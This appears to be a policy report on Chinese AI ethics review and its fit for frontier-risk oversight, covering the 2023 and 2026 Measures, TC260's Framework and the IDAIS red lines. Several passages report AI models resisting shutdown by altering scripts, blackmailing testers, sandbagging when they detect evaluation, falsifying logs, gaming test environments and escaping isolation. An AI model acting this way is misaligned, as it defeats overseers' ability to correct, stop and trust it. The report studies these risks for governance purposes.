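# Chinese ethics review as a possible channel for frontier AI safety oversight

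## How ethics review of AI works in China, and why it was proposed for frontier risks

Ethics review in China is a government-required check of a research or development project for ethical risk, done before the work begins and at intervals while it continues. Chinese regulators first developed it for medicine and the life sciences, and since December 2023 national rules have also applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). A committee inside the company, university or institute proposing the work does the first review. For a short list of sensitive activities, a panel of experts convened by a ministry or provincial authority then checks the committee's opinion.

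Officials mostly explain ethics review by citing familiar harms such as algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes. Some researchers worry about graver risks from the most capable AI systems, such as people losing control of them or terrorists using them to build weapons. It is an open question whether a procedure designed for the familiar harms could also address the graver risks. Few authors have discussed this directly, so most of the evidence comes from the rules themselves and short comments on them.

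### The rules from 2022 to 2026

In March 2022 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics (the 2022 Opinions), which set the overall design for all fields of science. *企业或需自设伦理委员会* (顾, 尤 and colleagues, 2023), by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, describes the early ethics documents as general guidance with few rules that an organisation could put into practice. The (Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews (the 2023 Measures) filled that gap. They took effect on 1 December 2023 and cover fields from stem cells to algorithms. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) and nine other bodies issued them with the approval of the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party organ (科技部, *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知*, 2023). In August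 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and ten other bodies published a draft of separate rules for AI. MIIT and nine other departments released the final version, the trial Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (the 2026 Measures), in April 2026.

The 2026 Measures supplement the 2023 Measures. According to the official account by MIIT's science and technology department (工业和信息化部科技司, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展*, 2026), the 2023 Measures supply the common procedure, and the 2026 Measures adapt the scope, the application papers and the points of review to AI. Many articles of the 2026 Measures refer back to the 2023 text, so readers have to consult both to learn, for instance, how an expert panel votes.

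MIIT's draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025) called for ethics committees only at organisations "with the necessary prerequisites". The final text drops that condition, but it may still not require every AI developer to have a committee. Article 9, as reprinted in a Chinese Academy of Sciences bulletin, *清风物语* (2026), requires organisations to set up committees in line with Article 4 of the 2023 Measures, 科技部's *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023). Article 4 makes a committee compulsory where AI research touches "科技伦理敏感领域" (ethically sensitive areas). The 2023 Measures do not define that phrase, so a company could still argue that its work lies outside these areas. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), a commentary with an unofficial English translation, reads the final text more broadly and concludes that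 every organisation engaged in AI development must now have a committee.

### One project from application to follow-up

Suppose a private company in Shanghai wants to develop an AI system that would run equipment in a chemical plant with little human supervision.

The project leader applies to the company's own ethics committee for review. If the company has no committee, or its committee is unable to do the review, the application goes to a service centre, an outside body that reviews projects for other organisations under government supervision. Under Article 12 of the 2026 Measures, the leader submits a plan covering the purpose of the work, its funding, the algorithms, the data sources, the testing methods, and the expected uses and users of the product. The leader also submits an assessment of the ethical risks that the expected uses could bring, plans for monitoring and emergencies,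 and a signed commitment to research ethics.

The committee then decides whether to accept the application and which procedure to use. Two members can review a project under a simplified procedure if its risks do not exceed those of daily life, and there is a faster one for public emergencies. The chemical-plant system would normally go to a full meeting. The 2023 Measures (in English as AGORA's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, 2023) require a committee to have at least seven members, some from other organisations. At least five must attend, and a decision needs two-thirds of those present. For AI projects, the committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The committee examines the project under six headings: human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy.

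Geopolitechs' English translation of Article 16 lists "approval after modification" as a possible decision, which can mislead readers into thinking the applicant may make the changes and proceed. The Chinese phrase, "修改后再审", means "review again after revision", so the changed project has to go back to the committee. The 2023 Measures provide for approval with modifications as a separate outcome. Committees may still be able to use it, because the list in Article 16 ends with "等" ("and so on").

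The next stage, expert re-review, applies only to the three kinds of development on the re-review list annexed to the 2026 Measures. One of them is highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety or health risks, so the chemical-plant system would very probably need it. The Shanghai company applies to its provincial-level authority; a state-owned enterprise under the central government would apply to the relevant ministry. The authority appoints a panel of at least five experts in the field, joined by specialists in ethics and law, and excludes members of the committee that did the first review. The panel mainly checks whether that committee's opinion complies with the law and assesses the risks and safeguards reasonably. It may also summon the developers for an explanation and look into anything else it thinks necessary. Two-thirds of all the experts must agree on approval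 or disapproval. The authority may hand this work to a service centre, but not to one that did the project's first review. Under Article 26, some services that another regulator already registers or approves may skip this stage.

The company's committee then makes the final decision, which it must base on the panel's opinion. An applicant who objects appeals to the same committee.

After approval, the committee reviews the project again at set intervals, which are shorter for activities on the re-review list. It may suspend or end the work. The project leader must report changes in risk as they appear. After a major change, a listed project must go through both reviews again. The company also registers its committee and any listed project on a national science and technology ethics platform, and submits yearly reports there.

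Geopolitechs compares this continuing supervision to the regulation of medicines. The comparison fits the follow-up better than the initial decision, because an outside regulator decides whether to approve a medicine, while the ethics committee reviewing an AI project is usually part of the company developing it.

MOST coordinates ethics review across all the sciences, and MIIT leads for AI, together with other departments. Individual ministries supervise their own sectors, and provincial authorities supervise their own territories. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, did not sign the 2023 Measures, but it is listed among the ten departments issuing the 2026 notice reproduced in GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026). The CAC separately runs registration, the filing of algorithms and generative AI services,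 which consumer chatbots in China are more likely to go through than ethics review.

Practice under the 2026 Measures is still at an early stage. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that MIIT began a pilot programme in May 2026 in provinces that host national AI pilot zones. On 26 August the ministry was still organising trials of review and services in several cities, according to a government press conference reported in *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (姜, 2026).

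### The terms used for frontier risks

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the agents built on them. An agent is a model that can use software tools and carry out a task over many steps. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) summarises work in which researchers at Shanghai AI Lab compared their own safety monitor with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the leading general models at the time.

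*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system. The clearest example would be an agent that evaded every attempt to switch it off. Laboratory experiments have found hints of behaviour that could lead to such a situation. Researchers from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile tested ten models in scenarios where they could complete the task only by acting maliciously. Concordia AI reports that some agents that expected a shutdown falsified logs and hid errors to keep running, and that eight of the ten models misbehaved more than 65% of the time. The scenarios were built to tempt the models, and the experimenters remained in charge throughout, so the study is evidence of a tendency rather than of an actual loss of control.

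*Catastrophic misuse* is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm. The standard example is a terrorist group using AI to help develop a biological weapon.

An *open-weight model*, such as Meta's Llama 2, is one whose developer publishes the weights, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone can run and alter it. In 2023, researchers from Shanghai AI Lab, Fudan University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, trained Llama 2 and several other open models on 100 malicious examples, which took an hour on one graphics processor. The altered models produced harmful content and otherwise stayed largely useful. Open weights pose a problem for any reviewer because a later decision to stop the project cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

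A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that would make severe harm possible. AutoControl Arena, a framework from a team at Fudan University, builds such tests for agents. The files, databases and tools in the test environment run as real code, while a language model writes the dialogue and other changeable parts. The team found that weaker agents did damage through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised harmful actions as legitimate work. This result is relevant to an overseer concerned with loss of control, because an agent that can hide what it is doing is harder for people to correct.

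### Where the proposal came from

The suggestion that ethics review might matter for AI safety dates from the weeks after the 2023 Measures came out. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, wrote in its late-2023 newsletter *AI Safety in China #4* that the system "may develop into an important tool for AI safety and governance in China". One reason it gave was the rules' detail, which would help enforcement and suggested long deliberation. It also pointed to the re-review item on highly autonomous systems, which could cover a broad range of AI.

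Concordia AI's newsletter observed that ethics review takes place during research and development, which was unusual among Chinese regulations. The same issue describes a draft standard that applies later in the process. In October 2023, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, proposed that providers of generative AI manually check 4,000 items of training data and put 1,000 test questions to the model, with pass marks of 96% and 90% respectively. The results would support their registration with the authorities. Companies would do these checks when they had a service to offer, and Concordia AI noted that the checks covered content, discrimination and privacy but not frontier safety. An ethics committee sees a plan before the system exists. This could matter a good deal for frontier AI, since an agent might cause harm during internal testing, and someone might steal a model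 before its release.

Concordia AI said the system's significance would depend on how stringently the authorities enforced it. Its assessment is only a few sentences long and does not explain how a committee would review a frontier model, so it reads more as an early suggestion of a possible channel than as a detailed proposal. Concordia AI was no more definite in 2026, when it wrote that further implementation details would determine the impact of the new Measures. It indicated that those details might come from two standards bodies, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which planned standards on risk assessment, review procedures and reviewers' skills. CAICT was also considering a service centre of its own.

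The reasons officials give for ethics review offer little direct support for using it to oversee frontier risks. MIIT's explanation of the 2026 Measures mentions algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes, and Xinhua's report on the pilot programme mentions discrimination and emotional dependence. Neither mentions weapons or systems that escape control.

Yet Chinese AI ethics documents have called for human control for years. In 2021 a government expert committee issued ethical norms for AI, reproduced in full in 科技部's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021). One of their six basic requirements was that AI be "controllable and trustworthy", which included people being able to halt an AI system at any time and AI staying under human control. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 asked developers to keep AI under human control and noted the importance of building an ethics review system. A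 research institute under MIIT went further in 中国电子信息产业发展研究院's *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025), which lists loss-of-control risk ("失控性风险") as one of five kinds of ethical risk from AI. In a state magazine, 王's *防风险，AI要有伦理边界* (2026) argued that the more autonomous AI becomes, the more carefully people must treat its ethical risks. None of these texts requires an ethics committee to test a frontier model, but they make it hard to argue that loss of control falls outside ethics. The Global AI Governance Initiative also called for joint efforts against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremist forces and transnational criminal groups, as Concordia AI reported.

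### What an oversight channel has to do

Concordia AI's condition about enforcement does not specify what the authorities would need to enforce. This report uses five functions as an analytical yardstick. They are not taken from any Chinese rule or named author.

Ethics review cannot help, however thorough it is, if the training of a new frontier model never reaches a reviewer, or reaches one only as a minor update to an approved project. Reviewers also need evidence of what the model can do. A developer's written plan can describe the model's purpose, but only tests on the model itself, such as dangerous-capability evaluations, can reveal its capabilities. Much of that evidence does not exist when reviewers receive the application, because the developer has not trained the model yet.

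Someone competent then has to judge the evidence. A lawyer and a software engineer may be able to recognise a biased hiring tool but not to tell whether a model's answers about a pathogen would help an attacker. The reviewer, or an authority behind the reviewer, must also be able to stop the work against the developer's wishes, and early enough to matter. For an open-weight model, that means before the developer publishes the weights. Finally, oversight must continue after approval, because developers go on training their models and connecting them to new tools, and a system that was harmless at one review may acquire a dangerous ability well before the next.

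## The frontier risks named in China's AI Safety Governance Framework

In China, the main reference for identifying AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework (the Framework), which lists risks and suggests countermeasures. The standards committee TC260 has issued a new version every September since 2024, and version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026. The listed risks range from chatbots that invent facts to models that resist shutdown.

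### Who wrote the Framework, and its legal force

TC260 drafted version 3.0 under the CAC's guidance. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the participants included a national institute for cyberspace research, the CAC's data and technology centre, other research institutes, and companies. Neither MIIT nor MOST, the two ministries that lead ethics review, appears in the announcement.

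The Framework is guidance, so a developer would not break any law by ignoring it. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when supervising companies. He also expected companies that follow it to earn more trust from customers.

Parts of the Framework may become binding later. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compared version 2.0 with voluntary AI risk guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, and expected China to turn its document into standards and regulation much faster. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan of the standards needed to implement it, and some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for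 agent safety, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a September 2026 Reuters story in The Standard.

### Three classes of risk

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides risks into three classes. *Inherent* risks are flaws in AI's models, algorithms, data and underlying computing systems. *Application* risks arise when people use AI, whether they make mistakes or mean harm. This class has separate entries for agents, for embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world) and for cyberattacks. *Derivative* risks, which the official English table of contents also calls "secondary", are wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethical norms. This class also includes the possibility that AI escapes human control.

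The Framework spreads frontier risks across three classes instead of giving them their own. A model disabling its shutdown script is an inherent risk, an agent attacking a computer network to finish its task is an application risk, and AI escaping human control altogether is a derivative risk. All three could be stages of a single event, so a reviewer who used the Framework as a checklist would need to consider the classes together.

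### How the passages on loss of control changed

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) treated loss of control as a future risk. A single sentence described AI that might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. TC260 listed this under "ethical risks", next to discrimination and changes in traditional views of employment, fertility and education.

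The framework's technical countermeasures for ethical risks were modest. Developers were to filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination, and AI systems in key sectors were to have emergency controls. These controls could help people stop a malfunctioning system in a hospital or power station, but they would do little about a model that had already copied itself to other computers.

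Version 2.0 covered the subject at greater length. China Daily (2025) reported that TC260 had added a governance principle on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control. It quoted Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Lab, who called the shift towards keeping technology under human control a "major leap". In a new appendix on trustworthy AI, TC260 put human control first and called for a system that would leave the final decision to people at critical stages. As a countermeasure for extreme situations, TC260 proposed "circuit breakers" and "one-click control". Sheehan and Singer cite Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, who considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates.

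By version 3.0, TC260 was describing some of this behaviour as something that models already do. An entry on behaviour that departs from expectations, filed under inherent model risks, covers models that break rules to complete a task. Such a model may obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box beside the entry gives three kinds of reported case:

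- Some models, after a user told them to shut down, altered or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the task.
- Some models recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better evaluation.
- Some models exploited weaknesses in the test environment to raise their scores, broke out of isolation and intruded into real outside systems.

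TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports and does not name the models. *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）* (2026), a report from CAICT, the think tank under MIIT, gives figures for similar behaviour. It cites Palisade Research experiments in which OpenAI's o3 refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests, and a safety test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, facing shutdown, tried blackmail 84% of the time. Both figures come from test scenarios, so they cannot show how often a model would behave this way in ordinary use. The third kind of case resembles an event outside the laboratory, mentioned in The Standard, in which escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model repository Hugging Face in July 2026.

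TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to control or interrupt AI and to trust safety test results. Unreliable test results are a particular problem for ethics review, because a committee that asked for a dangerous-capability evaluation could receive a reassuring result from a model that had detected the test.

Version 3.0 also covers self-improvement, which the 2024 sentence on loss of control left out. In the preface, TC260 says AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development through "自我递归提升" (recursive self-improvement). It asks whether the technology's speed and direction might exceed what people can foresee and control, and calls for vigilance.

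Version 1.0 still has the clearest wording on self-replication and power-seeking. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters, reported in September 2026 that the Framework recognises both possibilities. The article did not specify a version, but its list closely follows the sentence in the 2024 version.

The general principles changed too. In 2024, TC260 promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. Version 3.0 adds risks to human survival and development to that principle. The principle on loss of control now singles out agents and calls for laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control.

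### Weapons and cyberattacks

Version 1.0 already covered catastrophic misuse. TC260 warned that AI could greatly lower the skill non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It also warned of cyber weapons that find and exploit vulnerabilities automatically. Its countermeasures were to keep sensitive data from these weapons fields out of training and to trace the end use of AI systems.

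In version 2.0, TC260 added an explanation of how the knowledge might spread. Sheehan and Singer quote its warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". Unlike elsewhere in this report, "loss of control" here means that dangerous knowledge spreads beyond the people who guard it, which could happen even if the AI system follows its instructions.

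TC260 pointed in particular to retrieval-augmented generation, which lets a model look up documents while it answers. Extremists might use it to learn about weapons. The main countermeasure that Sheehan and Singer report is still excluding sensitive data from training, which would not stop a model from retrieving the same material later.

By their account, Version 2.0 was also the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models, including that criminals could use them to train "malicious models". They found the proposed remedy, a stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from open-weight models, unsatisfying. In 3.0, TC260 says more directly that people may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders find it hard to audit their safeguards.

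The opening chapter of version 3.0 calls for active research into shared norms for dealing with catastrophic risks. A commentary in the Korean outlet OhmyNews concludes that this version includes all the catastrophic risks discussed in the United States, along with Chinese concerns such as ideological security, but it does not quote a passage on weapons to support this.

The treatment of cyberattacks changed the most. The 2024 version described them as something people do with AI, such as generating malicious code or phishing emails. Version 3.0 gives them their own heading, with three entries. One covers attackers who can launch complex operations by giving instructions in ordinary language, and another covers defences that cannot keep up. In the third, an agent with a legitimate task forms the intention to attack by itself, crosses a security boundary and carries out the attack.

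No one has misused the AI in this last case, so it belongs as much to loss of control as to cybersecurity. An ethics committee would struggle to detect it from the papers it receives, because the application describes the system's purpose and expected users, and both could be harmless.

### Grading a system

Appendix 1 of version 3.0 contains principles for grading risk. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European standards project in China, identifies grading principles as one of the main additions of 2025. The principles use three factors:

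- the application scenario, or what the system is for and where it operates;
- the level of intelligence;
- the scale of application.

The OhmyNews commentary reports that the scheme has five grades and that individual industries are to have their own detailed rules. Sheehan and Singer considered the scheme rather high-level in 2025. Within ten days of releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on the subject.

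The Shanghai company's chemical-plant system would probably receive a grade in the upper part of the scale, even for the first plant, though the exact level would depend on the rules for the chemical industry. Its application scenario supports a high grade because a wrong decision could release toxic gas. Its level of intelligence does too, because the system would plan and act with little supervision. Its scale is small while the company runs it in one plant, but would grow if the company sold it to two hundred.

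A frontier model still in training is harder to grade because it has no users yet and its developer may not have decided on an application. The grade would then depend almost entirely on one of the three factors, the level of intelligence. If regulators gave the three factors equal weight, they might assign a low grade to a model with dangerous abilities until the company released it. Raising the grade at release would be too late if the model escaped during testing or if the company published its weights.

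A proposal in version 1.0 fits this situation better. TC260 suggested that AI systems be registered once their computing and reasoning capacities reached "a certain threshold", and that they have safety protection from design and testing onwards. This was an early form of a capability threshold, though TC260 gave no number and offered use in particular industries as an alternative trigger.

### The framework for agents

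Appendix 2 sets out a risk-management framework for agents. It supplements a list of agent risks in the main text, where TC260 describes stolen or excessive permissions, plans that drift from the user's intention, tampered tools and corrupted memory. Wen told CCTV News that agents now have a separate entry because what they do in a virtual environment can carry over into the physical world.

The OhmyNews commentary compares the appendix to personnel management. An organisation gives each agent a unique identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person approves high-risk operations. When the organisation retires an agent, it revokes the agent's credentials and stops any processes still running.

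In the chemical plant, the agent might be allowed to read every sensor but adjust only certain valves, within fixed limits. It would have to ask an engineer before restarting a reactor. If the company replaced it with a newer agent, technicians would cancel the old one's access so that a forgotten copy could not keep sending commands.

An ethics committee could ask for these practical precautions in a project's safety plan without knowing much about how models work. They are most useful against an agent that makes mistakes or is influenced by an attacker. They offer less protection against the behaviour in TC260's box, where a model obtains permissions that nobody gave it. Limits on permissions work only if the agent cannot get around the software that enforces them, and someone has to test this.

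### What the Framework says about ethics

Version 1.0 gives the strongest support for treating loss of control as a matter for ethics review, because TC260, a body under the internet regulator, classed it as an ethical risk. The classification did not create a duty for any committee.

According to Sheehan and Singer, version 2.0 contains a warning about new risks to scientific ethics in sensitive fields such as biology and genetics as biological information becomes more widely accessible. This warning is close to the concern about biological weapons, and Chinese ethics committees have long experience with biology.

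In version 3.0, the introduction to the risk classes mentions AI's effect on ethical norms and its possible escape from human control in the same sentence, and describes both as derivative risks. In an entry on robots that work closely with people, such as care robots, TC260 also lists a lack of ethical guidelines among the causes of physical and psychological harm.

Neither mention assigns a frontier risk to ethics review. The entries on deceiving evaluators, resisting shutdown and autonomous cyberattacks do not refer developers to an ethics committee, and TC260 does not list ethics review among the means in its principle on loss of control. The headings of the governance chapter, which cover top-level design, capacity, regulatory sandboxes, safety management and consensus, do not mention ethics either. These headings are weak evidence, since a paragraph on safety management could easily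 include ethics review.

Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun drew the connection a little more closely the day after the release. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that he listed ethics, along with laws, policies and other rules, as ways to prevent misuse and keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". He did not say which should address which risk.

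The change in classification both helps and hurts the proposal. When loss of control was classed as a distant ethical risk, ethics committees had a claim to review it but little to examine. Now that TC260 describes specific behaviours, a committee could ask a developer whether it had tested for each of them. It could ask this under "controllability", one of the six headings of review in the 2026 Measures. But TC260 presents these behaviours as defects in models, so regulators could just as reasonably give the job to technical testers under the CAC and leave ethics committees out.

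### How much priority loss of control receives

In May 2026, the CAC and two other central bodies named "operational loss of control" as a security risk of agents. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, according to The Standard. TC260 then put loss of control in the preface, the principles and the first box of the new Framework. Scientists in international dialogues, some of them Chinese, had gone further and asked for red lines that AI must not cross.

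A risk's prominence in the framework does not reliably show how much priority it receives. The opening chapter of version 3.0 calls AI innovation the first priority, and the chapter on risks lists foreign export controls as an inherent safety risk alongside flaws in chips and software. Sheehan and Singer observed in 2025 that control over politically sensitive content had been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, while other concerns had played a supplementary role, and they expected this to continue.

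A CAICT report of 24 November 2025 explicitly ranked risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. Severe and likely risks that current systems already show came first. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries received medium priority because they are likely but less severe. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) received "medium-low priority". CAICT considered the possible harm very severe, but thought it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

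The ranking is reasonable if the estimate of likelihood is sound, but CAICT's own January 2026 report gives reasons to doubt that anyone can estimate likelihood well. According to the report, developers cannot predict which abilities will emerge in a large model, and the probability of events such as the use of AI for biological or chemical weapons is hard to calculate. A method that multiplies severity by likelihood, or weighs the two together, will tend to rank a risk lower when its likelihood is merely unknown.

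Events since November 2025 also bear on the estimate. Besides the Hugging Face intrusion, The Standard reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute in August 2026. Both incidents make the early stages of loss of control look less remote, which should raise its priority under CAICT's criteria, though neither amounts to full loss of control.

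CAICT's testing suggests that it has put more effort into practical problems. In the November report, it rated nine of 15 open coding models medium risk and two high risk. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. The report did not discuss nuclear, biological or chemical risks, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president had publicly stressed their importance. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, noticed a similar narrowing in CAICT's safety benchmark. In ChinAI, he recalls that the first edition, in April 2024, tested whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity, while the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination.

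These choices could directly affect ethics review through the standards and possible service centre that CAICT has been planning. If CAICT carried its 2025 ranking into that work, reviewers would learn to prioritise leaks from a customer-service chatbot over an agent that resists shutdown.

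## What Chinese scientists have asked for in international safety dialogues

Some Chinese scientists have given loss of control far more weight than CAICT did in its ranking, mostly in joint statements with foreign colleagues. The main series comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), non-governmental meetings that Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University started in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Yao and Bengio have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. At each of the five meetings so far, participants have signed a statement naming risks and asking for specific kinds of oversight.

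The China-based signatories include university scientists, company executives and, from 2024, people close to government. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists them for the first four meetings. For the fifth, Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names only Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, though others may have signed.

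| Meeting | Signatories based in China |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin (Tsinghua); Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences); Zhang Hongjiang (Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, BAAI) |
| Beijing, March 2024 | The same four; Fu Ying (former vice foreign minister); Xue Lan (Tsinghua); Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan (BAAI); Yang Yaodong (Peking University); Zhang Peng (Zhipu AI); Li Hang (ByteDance); Tian Tian (RealAI); Tian Suning (AsiaInfo) |
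| Venice, September 2024 | Yao; Fu; Xue; Zeng; Zhang Hongjiang; Wang; Yang Yaodong; He Tianxing (Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute); Tang Jie (Zhipu AI); Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao (Shanghai AI Lab) |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Yao; Zhang Ya-Qin; Fu; Xue; Tian Tian; He; Lu; Fu Jie (Shanghai AI Lab); Xu Wei (Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute); Zhu Yibo (StepFun); Gao Qiqi and Pan Xudong (Fudan University); Wei Kai and Hu Naying (CAICT); Brian Tse (Concordia AI) |
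| London, April 2026 | Yao; Zhang Ya-Qin |

### Ditchley and Beijing: registration and red lines

At Ditchley the scientists warned that frontier systems might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, and that future systems might escape human control. Their statement, IDAIS (2023), gives a fairly complete outline of a regulatory system. Anyone creating, selling or using a model above a certain capability threshold would have to register it, including open-source copies and derivatives. Governments would monitor large data centres, which could help them notice unregistered training runs.

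Developers of frontier models would also have to undergo independent audits of their information security and model safety. They would give the authorities their risk assessments, risk-management policies and predictions of how their systems would behave. If a system crossed a red line, the developer would have to terminate it and all its copies immediately. Developers of the most advanced models would have to satisfy regulators, both during training and before deployment, that no red line would be crossed. The Ditchley text did not specify the red lines.

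The participants drew them five months later in Beijing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five, and describes the list as non-exhaustive:

1. Autonomous replication or improvement: a system should not have the ability to copy itself or make itself better "without explicit human approval and assistance". Creating a new system of similar or greater ability counts as well as making an exact copy.
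2. Power seeking: a system should not act "to unduly increase its power and influence".
3. Assisting weapon development: a system should not "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons.
4. Cyberattacks: a system should not be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
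5. Deception: a system should not be able to mislead the people who design or regulate it, in a consistent way, about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception prohibit abilities, so a model could cross them in a laboratory test without ever having harmed anyone. The line on power seeking prohibits actions, so a tester would have to observe the model seeking power, and people could easily disagree about what counts as "unduly". The line on deception also guards against a model misleading testers about the other four.

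In Beijing the scientists placed the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. Acceptable evidence included rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs. They also extended registration to training runs, with a threshold based on either compute (the amount of calculation used in training) or capability. The choice matters for review before a project starts, because a developer can state its planned compute at that point but not the model's abilities.

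### Venice: a safety case before further training

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice dialogue, proposes a second kind of threshold, an early-warning threshold, set at a level of ability which indicates that a model may be close to a red line. Models below it would need only limited testing. For a model above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that convinces the scientific community the design is safe, as engineers in other safety-critical industries already do. The signatories argued that tests can raise an alarm but give too coarse a picture of a model to guarantee its safety.

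States could then require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or deployed it. Auditors would need access to the developer's staff, systems and records. After deployment, the developer would keep monitoring the model, and automated checks would shut it down if someone ran it in conditions the safety case did not cover.

In their central request, the signatories said that frontier developers "must" demonstrate to domestic authorities that their systems will not cross red lines. They said only that states "could" require expert approval. Of the requests, expert approval most resembles expert re-review in China, since in both cases outsiders judge a developer's argument before the work goes ahead.

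### Shanghai and London: risks already present

According to IDAIS's summary of the Shanghai statement, the scientists said that some current systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine" their creators' safety and control efforts. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that earlier statements had placed such risks mainly in the future. The scientists called for mandatory safety evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and monitoring before and after deployment. They also wanted red lines that an international body could help verify, and research into systems that are safe by design.

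The London meeting, held at the Royal Society in April 2026, focused on misuse. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the signed text in Chinese and English. The signatories expected that groups or individuals with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and thought biological misuse would follow soon after. They mentioned loss of control only as one of the broader risks to come.

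The signatories' requests on cyberattacks are the most specific in the series. They wanted governments and developers to jointly set thresholds of cyber capability. A model that reached one would have to undergo testing before deployment, and its developer would delay the release to give people time to repair vulnerabilities. The delay would matter most for open-weight models, whose release is irreversible. The signatories wanted a "legal compact" to establish these requirements because they did not think voluntary commitments were enough.

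For biological risks, the signatories proposed tiers of oversight modelled on biosafety levels, the scale that matches a laboratory's precautions to the danger of the organisms it handles. The authorities would get early access to potentially dangerous systems and test them, so that "consequential judgements are not left to developers alone". Review by the developer's own ethics committee would not meet that request by itself, even if the committee had outside members.

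### The requests as a specification

The table below combines the most specific requests from the five meetings. No single statement contains all of them, and a government could adopt some without the others.

| Question | What the scientists asked for |
|---|---|
| Who must report? | Developers of frontier models, and anyone selling or using a model above the registration threshold, including open-source copies and derivatives |
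| At what threshold? | A level of compute or capability for registration; a separate early-warning level for stricter checks |
| With what evidence? | Risk assessments, predictions of the model's behaviour and tests for dangerous capabilities; above the early-warning level, a safety case |
| Checked by whom? | Independent auditors and experts, with regulators having the final say; for cyber and biological abilities, domestic evaluators as well |
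| When? | During training, before deployment and after it |
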